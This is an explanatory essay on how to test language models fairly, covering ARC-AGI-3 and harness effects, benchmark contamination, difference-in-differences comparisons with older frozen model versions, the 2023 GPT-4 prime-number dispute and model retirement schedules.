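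A researcher can also test a model on a programming language that is new to it. A little-used language will be less familiar than Python, but its manual is probably online and may be in the training data. It is safer to invent a language, write an interpreter for it, and put its full description in the prompt. The tasks should be ones the model can already do in Python, such as reversing a list. Otherwise, if the model fails, the researcher won't know whether the cause was the language or the task.

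### Controls

A low score on an unfamiliar task can have many causes besides an inability to adapt. Psychologists who study animals have long dealt with this problem, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) brought their methods to AI. In one animal experiment, a rat looks for food in a maze with eight arms and has to remember which arms it has already searched. The experiment tests memory only if the rat can walk, wants the food, and can't do well without remembering, for example by following a smell.

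Beyret and colleagues also point out that these experimenters usually care about how an animal behaves the first time it encounters a type of maze. Training on similar mazes would spoil the experiment, though such training was standard practice in AI research. Because an AI system, unlike a rat, may not start with the basic skills, Beyret and colleagues provided a playground where systems could learn to push objects and move around obstacles before the secret tests.

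For a language model, the most useful control is the same task with familiar rules, in the same format and the same harness. If a model gets 95% with ordinary jugs and 60% with leaky ones, it can evidently read the prompt and write a valid answer. Human solvers can then help to show how much harder the leaky version is in itself. If people's scores fall from 90% to 80%, the model has lost 25 points more than they have:

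extra loss = (95 − 60) − (90 − 80) = 25

This correction is rough, because people have also practised with ordinary jugs, and a version that is harder for people may not be harder for a model in the same way. A tester can match the two versions more closely by giving them solutions of similar length, and can also check that an older model with neither version in its training data does equally well on both.

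Human scores also depend on whether they measure individuals or groups. In an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the head of the ARC Prize Foundation said that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, although any group of five to ten people would together have found all the answers. Someone who knew only that humans could solve every task might think a model had to score 100% to match the average person, which is 34 points too high.

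Finally, the tester should look at how a model failed. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize wrote out a strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. A model that works out what a button does but forgets it ten moves later may only need a harness with a better memory, while a model that never works it out has a different problem.

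### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules the player isn't told, as in the fourth version of the jug puzzle. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player can find out the goal and what the keys do only by playing.

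Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers allowed basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, but no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they avoided resemblances to existing video games. To keep players from winning by guessing, they tested the games with random players for up to a million steps. After the first level, a random player was supposed to win no more than once in 10,000 tries.

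The 25 public games serve as a demonstration. ARC Prize uses another 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through an API, and reserves 55 fully private games for its competition. The private games are harder, and the designers gave them mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. After what had happened to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, they wanted practice on the public games to be of limited use.

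The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished the level. There is a cap, so that one very quick solution can't make up for many failures. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a model that completes only the introduction at human speed gets 6.7%.

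Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. It sent the other games back to their designers. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true because of this selection, and it doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. The baseline for each level also leaves out anyone who got stuck on it.

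### From under 1% to 100%

At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It could have got this score by finishing only the first of five levels in every game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as the human baseline. The best scores then rose very quickly.

| Model, month of test in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
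| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The July score for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported a score of 79% for Fable in November, and Faisal gives 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same model at 97.72% without mentioning a harness. The list's figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon matches Faisal's figure for an adapted harness, so the list probably shows each model's best result. Comparing Fable's 97.72% with Astra's 70.3% ranks the two models correctly but greatly overstates the gap between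 them.

### The effect of the harness

The standard harness discards a model's hidden reasoning after every move, so the model keeps only what it writes in its visible replies. The adapted harness uses features provided by the model's developer to keep that reasoning between moves and to summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

The difference led to a dispute in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at ARC-AGI-3 even though it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reported that the model did much better with retained reasoning and summaries turned on. No leading model had got past the first level of one public game with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with these settings. According to The Decoder,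 ARC Prize replied that it left out such settings to keep the comparison between companies fair. ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different settings suggest that memory matters more than the amount of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
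| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, the model did worse with a little hidden reasoning than with none. This may be because, with none, it did its thinking in the visible replies, which the harness kept. On the adapted harness, the effort setting made almost no difference.

Astra's adapted score of 99.9% is probably a better estimate of whether it can learn an unfamiliar game than its standard score. The adapted harness contains no advice about the games, and a person who plays them can remember her last move and why she made it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% mainly to the software, which is a fair warning against comparing it with other companies' standard scores. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies under identical conditions.

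Before launch, ARC Prize asked outside researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. In a variant of the game TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. Its own example is more mixed, because neither game was among the original three and the harness still helped in one of them. The TR87 result also means that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and choose sensible moves in at least some games on which it officially scored zero.

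### Public games, leaked games and practice

Scores on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games are nearly useless as evidence of adaptation. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests the program against what it has observed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with this harness and 13.33% on the same games in ARC Prize's own test. The method may well be good, but its designers could study the games. They also reran the games with low scores on a stronger setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

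The semi-private games offer better protection, though they have passed through the developers' servers many times. ARC Prize tested at least four earlier OpenAI models on them before GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody has reported that OpenAI trained on these games, but ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of leakage.

GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This could mean that it learned the rules faster than people do, or that it already knew them and could skip the exploration. ARC Prize records the fewest actions needed by somebody who fully understands a game, so it could check how close Astra came to that number on its first visit. If Astra hardly explored, it would be more likely that it had trained on leaked games or very similar ones. But its notes, as ARC Prize describes them, look more like those of a player working things out. Astra invented a compact notation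 for each game and used it to record rules, positions and unfinished plans.

The competition provides a check on leakage, because contestants' systems run without internet access and the organisers guard the games closely. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single processor. The entry tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. None of its weights were trained on the test games. High scores are therefore possible without leaked games, at least for systems built with ARC-AGI-3 in mind.

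Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. After the launch, developers could generate lookalikes, as they may have done for ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI collected data for GPT-6 Astra until August, more than four months after the launch. ARC Prize tries to discount systems prepared specially for its test, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

The rise on the standard harness, from 0.5% to at least 70% in eight months, can't be due to the adapted harness. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that ARC Prize reworded the standard prompt to encourage models to carry notes forward, which may have helped a little. But most of the rise must come from the models, through some mixture of general ability and practice on games. It's unlikely that practice alone explains their improvement, because the private games have unfamiliar mechanics, and a model that had learned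 only a few types of game should have failed on many of the 55.

A perfect score leaves no room to measure further progress. ARC Prize also stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations, and it doesn't consider Astra's result proof of general intelligence. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in early 2027 and will require new ideas, according to Faisal.

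### Open problems

The answer to an unsolved mathematics problem can't have leaked into a model's training data, because nobody knows it yet. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 and which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported at the time that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

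These results show that a model, with whatever help it had, can produce mathematics that no person had managed. For the Riemann hypothesis, the help included Alpöge, who guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The models had presumably read a great deal about both problems, but they could not have memorised these results from that text. Generous marking could not have inflated the results either, since a proof is either valid or not.

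No one had solved the problems before, but developers train models on a very large scale to prove theorems. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is therefore not a test of the fourth degree, as a game with unlabelled buttons is. A proof is much stronger evidence that a model can do mathematics than that it can, say, run a warehouse.

These proofs are also weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Suppose a company tries a model on 1,000 open problems and announces only the three it solves. The success rate is 0.3%, but the public doesn't hear about the failures. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Repeated attempts can be very valuable, because one proof is enough, but one success among them is a poor reason to expect success on the next attempt.

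To estimate a success rate, a tester could fix a list of open problems and a budget for each, then publish every result. The rate would still be hard to interpret. A single success proves that a model has the ability, but a failure is weak evidence that it doesn't, because nobody knows in advance how difficult an open problem is, and some may have no solution of the kind requested.

According to Faisal, the organisers of ARC Prize think their games and the proofs both draw on goal-setting, planning, memory and exploration. This is plausible, but GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a reason not to use one as a substitute for the other. The model had solved a famous open problem and still scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, because the harness kept discarding its reasoning. The game score therefore understated its ability, and someone relying on the proof would not have predicted how it would do in that setup.

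### Learning inside a new setting

Some tests measure how well a model learns in an unfamiliar setting, as a new accountant learns a company's invoicing rules on the job. The model first practices in the setting, then gets new tasks that depend on what it could have learned there.

*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 24 simulated business environments, such as a medical records system or an employee database, each with five training tasks and five test tasks. The tasks depend on invented company rules that a model couldn't have learned from general text, such as which customers get priority or when an invoice expires. Each training task reveals only some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. For example, a test task might require a priority rule from one training task and a blacklist from another, so copying a previous answer won't work.

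The model's weights stay fixed. An agent works through the training tasks and writes what it has learned into a file, which a fresh copy of the agent reads before the test. Depending on the condition, the agent receives the correct answers during practice, only the scores of its own attempts, or no feedback. In a fourth condition, it takes the test without practice.

To find out how well a model could do if it knew everything, the researchers also gave one all the hidden rules along with the training answers. It scored 91.6%. This serves as the control for format and harness, because it means that most failures without the rules come from not knowing them. It also allows a fairer measure of learning than the raw gain:

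share of the gap closed = (score after practice − score before) / (91.6 − score before)

| Model | Before practice | After practice with answers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.6% | 67.1% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4% | 64.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 43.6% | 48.8% | 11% |

Before practice, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek's model by only 6 points. With practice, it learned about three times as much as DeepSeek's model did, a difference that an ordinary test would not have shown.

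All four agents in the study also improved at least slightly with every kind of practice, even without feedback. Some of the gain must therefore come from getting to know the environment, such as how to search the database, rather than from learning the house rules. Comparing practice with and without feedback partly separates the two effects.

The size of the gains depends partly on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept an environment only if a trial agent scored about 40% to 60% without practice, improved by roughly 10 to 30 points with the correct answers, and stayed below 80% afterwards. The trial agent ran on GPT-5.5, so that model's 15-point gain is close to what the selection required. The differences between models and the gap to 91.6% are more informative, though the selection ensured that some gap would remain.

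What an agent learned in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. In a small experiment with three environments, the researchers gave agents files that had been written in a different environment. Files based on correct answers lowered the score in five of six cases, by up to 5 points. Files based on an agent's own scored attempts did better. Half of them raised the score, by as much as 6.5 points, and the worst lowered it by 1 point. These figures are uncertain because each environment had only five test tasks, but they suggest that an agent that learns from correct answers may record one company's habits as general rules, much as a model can learn the quirks of a particular benchmark.

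## Older frozen versions as comparison points

Building a new setting like those in GDPevo takes a lot of work. A tester with only an ordinary test can learn more from it by also running it on an older version of the model. That version has to be frozen, so that nothing people wrote afterwards could have changed its weights.

Say a developer froze version O in December 2025, and someone wrote a programming task in March 2026. If O solves the task, the tester can rule out training on that task as the reason, even without knowing anything about O's training data. O may still have trained on something similar or found the answer online during the test.

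She learns much less if O fails and the current version, N, succeeds. N may be better at programming, may have trained on the task, or both. With a few hundred tasks, she would probably find many that only N solves, since newer models are usually better. She needs a way to estimate how much of the improvement came from training on the tasks.

### Two versions and two tests

One way is to run both versions on two tests. P is the known test, which may have reached N's training data. Q is a fresh test of the same kind and difficulty, which the tester writes after the developer has frozen N. If N improved only in ability, it should gain about as much on P as on Q. The difference between the two gains is

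excess gain = (N_P − O_P) − (N_Q − O_Q)

where N_P is N's score on P, and so on.

| | P, known test | Q, fresh test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older version O | 60% | 58% |
| Newer version N | 85% | 70% |
| Gain | 25 points | 12 points |

The excess is 25 − 12, or 13 points. Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. If the tester had run only N, she would have seen a 15-point gap between the tests, but O's scores suggest that 2 of those points come from P being easier.

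Percentage points can mislead near the top of the scale, because a model that already scores 85% can't gain another 25 points. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), have no upper limit. On that scale, N gained 1.33 on P and 0.52 on Q, an excess of about 0.80. N's odds of solving an item therefore rose about 3.8-fold on P and 1.7-fold on Q.

The excess can even have opposite signs on the two scales. If O scored 60% on P and 85% on Q, and N scored 80% and 95%, the excess would be 10 percentage points but −0.23 in log-odds. A tester who got that result would need a Q closer to P in difficulty before drawing any conclusion about exposure.

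She would also need many items. With 200 in each test, and assuming that the items O solves but N misses make up 5% of each test, the 13-point excess has a standard error of about 5 points. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 23 points, so she could be fairly confident that there was an excess but not about how large it was.

### Assumptions behind the comparison

The 13 points measure exposure to test P only if the older version, O, predates both tests, better ability would have raised both scores equally, and neither version scores near the top or bottom of the scale.

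If an old version scores zero on both tests, its scores don't show which test is easier, which is a practical problem on hard benchmarks. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, so it would be a poor comparison point for that test.

Contamination of O can hide contamination of N. If related material had already raised O's score on P by 5 points, O's clean score would have been 55%, and the excess would have been 18 points instead of 13.

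The assumption of equal gains is the hardest to check. If P contained Python bugs and Q contained Rust bugs, a developer that had spent the year improving its model's Python would produce an excess even if no items had leaked. Matching P and Q more closely avoids this, but then training on that kind of task raises both scores and cancels out. Some or all of N's 12-point gain on Q could therefore come from such training. The tester could catch this with a less similar Q, but would then have less reason to expect equal gains.

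The comparison can also miss contamination. If P were the copied MuSR mysteries and Q the unseen ones, Olmo 3's excess would have been close to zero, even though its whole gain came from the copies. A small excess is therefore weak evidence that N has become more capable in general.

Comparing the probabilities that O and N give to a single item's text is an unreliable way to tell whether N was trained on it. A much higher probability from N may mean that it was, but Fu and colleagues cite two studies in which reference models of this sort did little better than random guessing. An average over hundreds of scores is more dependable, but it can't identify which items leaked.

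### Studies around training cutoffs

Most of the early studies only compared a model's results on items from before and after its training cutoff, without using an older version to check whether the later items were harder.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) followed up an informal observation by Horace He, who had given GPT-4 some of the easiest problems on the programming contest site Codeforces. The model solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The researchers collected about 8,100 Codeforces problems and more than 800 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles usually solved by programming. They tested March 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both with a stated training cutoff of September 2021.

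They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. A model that had learned solutions from that code should do better on widely copied problems, but only on those from before the cutoff. For Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5%. For later problems the change was 0.0%, with a 95% interval from −1.4% to 1.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

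The effect was small, though, and would raise a pass rate of 20% to about 20.7%. The corresponding figure for the older Project Euler problems was 47.8%, which would raise a 20% pass rate to 27%. GPT-4 solved none of the 73 newer Project Euler problems, which looks damning but also makes it impossible to tell whether GitHub copies would have mattered.

Some of the other evidence fits contamination less well. If GPT-4 had memorised problems from GitHub, one might expect it to recall the titles of the most copied ones more easily, but it didn't. The problems also changed, with the median input in the public Codeforces test cases growing from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. Harder problems could explain the lower scores after the cutoff, but they less obviously explain why the link with GitHub disappeared, so that disappearance is the stronger evidence of contamination.

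Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, looked at whole datasets instead of single problems. They tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 text classification datasets and checked whether each model beat the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most common label. Models were much more likely to beat it on datasets released before the developer collected the model's training data.

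In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the training data and the model couldn't produce examples of the task on request. The model did significantly better than the baseline in only one of them. These results are good evidence about early models, but not about current ones, which have proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

Li and Flanigan considered whether the later datasets were simply harder. Smaller models they fine-tuned on each dataset did about equally well on old and new ones, with almost no correlation between accuracy and release year (R² = 0.001). This only partly answers the objection, because fine-tuning teaches a model what a dataset's labels mean, while GPT-3 had to infer this from a prompt. Several of the newer datasets covered unusual material, such as statements in legal wills and metaphors in headlines, which could have made them harder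 for GPT-3 but not for a fine-tuned model.

Their study also roughly amounts to a two-by-two comparison of an older and a newer model on older and newer datasets. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3, davinci-001, on data up to October 2019, and davinci-002 on data up to June 2021. Davinci-002 had higher average accuracy than davinci-001 on datasets released before 2021, but lower average accuracy on later ones. General improvement alone would not produce that pattern. Li and Flanigan suspected contamination, though training on familiar kinds of classification task could have had the same effect.

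### Newer studies with less sign of contamination

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover findings from published machine-learning papers. In one task, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long prompt. The agent has to design and run experiments, and its F₁ score combines the share of its claims that match the paper's findings with the share of those findings it recovered.

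The researchers rated each of the 30 main tasks for difficulty and compared the tasks from before each model's knowledge cutoff with those from after it. These are the results for an agent running on GPT-5, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

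Without adjusting for difficulty, the older tasks average about 44 and the newer ones 30. More than half of that gap comes from the choice of tasks, though it could easily be mistaken for an effect of contamination. A third of the older tasks were easy, compared with one in twelve of the newer ones. With the same mix of difficulty as the older tasks, the newer ones would have averaged about 38.

The remaining 6 points come entirely from the medium tasks, and the difference is reversed on the hard ones. With an agent running on o4-mini, older tasks had an advantage only in the easy group. Wang and colleagues conclude that older tasks had no consistent advantage, but they note that this doesn't prove there was no contamination. With so few tasks in each group, they could have missed a moderate effect.

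I don't think FIRE-Bench contradicts the Codeforces study. A model can pass a Codeforces problem by reproducing a memorized solution. Exposure probably helps less with tasks like FIRE-Bench's, where an agent that has memorized a paper's conclusion still has to write code, run it and report what it found.

FIRE-Bench states cutoffs of June 1, 2024 for o4-mini and September 30, 2024 for GPT-5, which would also allow a proper two-by-two comparison. Nine of its tasks fall between those dates and twelve come after both. With o4-mini as O and GPT-5 as N, the nine could serve as P and the twelve as Q, but a useful estimate would require many more tasks.

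*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,386 scientific papers published from 2024 onward. For models without public weights, it used the earliest version still available, since a later one might have trained on more recent papers. This was sensible but not enough for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a stated cutoff of April 2024, which falls within the period the papers came from, and three models had no official cutoff.

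Liu and colleagues repeated the tests using only papers from after July 2024. In the task of identifying the earlier work that had inspired a paper, scores hardly changed. GPT-4o's score, for instance, went from 45.7% to 45.2%. They attribute the differences to normal variation between samples and conclude that their method avoids contamination.

That conclusion is less secure for another of their tasks, in which a model chooses the real hypothesis over an invented one and has to be right whichever comes first. All eight models with a stated cutoff in that comparison did better on the later papers. Two of the three without one did worse. Taking Claude 3.5 Sonnet as O and DeepSeek-V3, one of those two, as N, the excess is

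(76.4 − 77.7) − (72.4 − 79.1) = 5.4 points

Exposure to papers from early 2024 could produce this result, but so could chance or the models' strong tendency to choose whichever hypothesis comes first, which caused most of the mistakes on this task. Claude's cutoff is also too late for it to be a clean O for papers from the first months of 2024. The calculation is therefore only a reason to check DeepSeek-V3 more closely.

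### Material that gets past a cutoff

All of these studies depend on dates, which can be wrong in several ways.

A test item may have been in use before its official release. Li and Flanigan found that later versions of GPT-3 did surprisingly well on FOMC, a financial dataset released after OpenAI had collected the training data for those versions, and could also produce examples of the task. FOMC's creators had tried the dataset on GPT-3 before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then trained on the inputs from those trials. If so, indirect leakage had contaminated the dataset before its public release.

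A model may have been trained on some data from after its stated cutoff. Roberts and colleagues point out that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after September 2021. A stated date may also mark only the end of the period the model knows best, as one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's two dates does. If the date for GPT-5 in FIRE-Bench is of this kind, some of the twelve "after" tasks may have been in GPT-5's training data.

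Fine-tuning can add newer material to an older base model. Vicuna's developers, for example, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on data from ChatGPT. Li and Flanigan searched this data and found 33 examples of a task called RTE, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Someone who relied on LLaMA's cutoff would have missed these examples. Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on RTE than LLaMA did. The examples may have helped, but Alpaca, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA, gained 24.2 points on a dataset with no examples in its fine-tuning data.

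A tester can avoid most of these problems by using the date on which the developer froze the weights instead of the stated cutoff. The name `o3-2025-04-16` refers to a snapshot from April 16, 2025. If that snapshot hasn't changed, a question she wrote in May 2025 can't have been in its training data, regardless of what OpenAI had collected or when it did the fine-tuning. She can't use items from between the cutoff and the freeze, but that matters little if she is writing new ones anyway.

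Before it was frozen, an older model may have trained on problems equivalent to a new contest problem, so solving the new one doesn't prove that the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### The dispute over prime numbers

An old version and a new one may also respond differently to the same prompt. In 2023, such differences led to a public argument about whether GPT-4 was getting worse.

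In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared snapshots of GPT-4 from March and June 2023. In one test, they asked the model whether a number was prime and told it to think step by step. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

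A model that always answers "yes" would score 100% on a test that only asks whether prime numbers are prime, without knowing any mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

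Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own in a revision that October. On the larger set, GPT-4's overall accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between the two versions. The March version correctly identified about 70% of the composites, which seems to conflict with what Narayanan and Kapoor found.

The choice of numbers probably explains most of this. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of those have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. The March version could have recognised many of these easy composites and still guessed "prime" for the rest.

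The June version had also stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The average response shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June because the model no longer wrote out any steps. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the difference between the versions therefore came from the June version ignoring that instruction.

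In March, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" first and then reason its way to the conclusion that the number was prime, but the scoring counted the first answer. By June it usually reasoned first, and its accuracy had risen from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model can have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. In slides from October 2023, they added that users might need slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. They also argued that capabilities come from pretraining, so regular fine-tuning should leave them largely unchanged. That last argument is less convincing now. For example, Kimi K2.7 Code's gains from further reinforcement learning look like more than a change in how it responds to prompts.

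There is strong evidence from 2023 that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but much weaker evidence that it had lost any mathematical ability. No one showed that the June version could have matched the March score with a better prompt, either.

A change like this can completely mislead the two-by-two comparison. Take the March version of GPT-4 as O, the June version as N, the primes as P and the composites as Q:

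(2.4 − 97.6) − (99.8 − 70.4) = −124.6 points

This number comes mostly from the model switching its usual answer. No plausible amount of exposure would produce it. With real tests the effect would be smaller and harder to spot. For example, the correct answer might be "yes" in most of P but only half of Q.

The tester can guard against this by balancing the answers in both tests and reading some responses. She can also try the same number of prompts with each version on spare items, then report results for a shared prompt and for each version's best prompt. If the excess appears with only one prompt, it probably reflects behaviour more than exposure.

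Anyone comparing a model with an older frozen version should also check how the answers are scored. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% in the March 2023 version to 10% in the June version. The June version had begun adding text around the code, and the scoring program tried to run the whole response. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this didn't test whether the code itself was correct.

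### How long old versions last

Testers can't make these comparisons once the developer has withdrawn the old version, as researchers testing ChatGPT's stance detection found in 2023. Under current retirement schedules, testers have between one and two and a half years to make them. The table combines dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent list.

| Version | Date in its name | End of standard API access |
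|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o, August snapshot | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 1, 2025 | January 22, 2027 |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises six months for most generally available models, though it gave only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they operate, so a version that Anthropic has withdrawn may still be available from one of them. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

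These dates matter because Q has to be newer than N. Someone who wants to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Fable 5.2 must write fresh questions and run them on Opus 4.5 before January 22, 2027. Saved answers to an old test will still be useful after that, but she won't be able to get Opus 4.5's answers to new questions. If she already has a secret set of questions, she could run it on Opus 4.5 before the shutdown, but the developer would then receive the questions.

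A tester may not be able to run both versions with the same settings, even while both are available. Chen and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0.1 to make GPT-4's answers more consistent. Anthropic's newer models accept only the default temperature, and the latest version of its API has removed the setting for every model. A tester who has old Claude results from a low temperature would need to rerun the old model at the default, if it is still available.

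Giving both versions the same practice before the test is also becoming harder. The comparison of 56 base models relied on downloaded weights, which anyone can fine-tune. OpenAI has been closing its self-service fine-tuning, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs.

Anthropic acknowledges that when models are retired, researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, asked what happens if Anthropic doesn't last, and suggested that it arrange for others to take over the weights.

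The bigger limitation for testers is that preserving a model's weights doesn't give anyone access to them. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, researchers can still apply to use that model through the API, and Anthropic intends to approve requests liberally. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models.

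Opus 3 is a useful comparison point for tests written since early 2024 if it can solve a fair share of the items. For harder tests, Anthropic could run outside researchers' questions on the weights it has preserved and return the answers. That would cost much less than keeping every model online, but the researchers would have to trust Anthropic with the questions and the procedure.

A downloaded copy is the safest choice. Of the models in ResearchBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku are no longer available through Anthropic's API, but anyone who saved Llama 3.1 can still run it. O and N can come from different developers, so a tester could use an old open model as O for a new commercial one, although the same tests are less likely to be equally hard for two unrelated models.

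### Models trained up to a chosen date

A researcher who doesn't trust stated cutoffs can train her own model using only text from before a chosen date. She then controls O's training data and can keep the weights indefinitely. She could also train a series of models that are identical except that each one's data ends a year later than the last. If accuracy on a test jumped with the first model whose data covered the test's year of publication, but accuracy on similar tests from other years didn't jump at that point, exposure to the test would be the most likely reason.

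A model trained only on text from before 1930 can't have read a Python program. If it could write a short one after seeing a few examples in the prompt, it would have had to learn the necessary rules from those examples, aided by general skills from old books. With a modern model, nobody could separate this learning from practice on Python code in its training data.

However, the date filter has to keep out later text. Web pages change, so a page dated 2018 may contain a paragraph from 2024, and a scanned book from 1920 may include a modern introduction. The researcher would also have to be careful when turning the base model into an assistant, because demonstrations from present-day writers or a current chatbot would add later knowledge, much as the ChatGPT data did with Vicuna.

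The other difficulty is size, because less text survives from earlier periods and few researchers can afford to train a model as large as the commercial ones. If the date-limited model fails a test that a current model passes, the cause may be its size, its smaller training set or the missing years. To isolate the effect of the missing years, a researcher would have to train a second model of the same size on the same amount of text, with a later cutoff.
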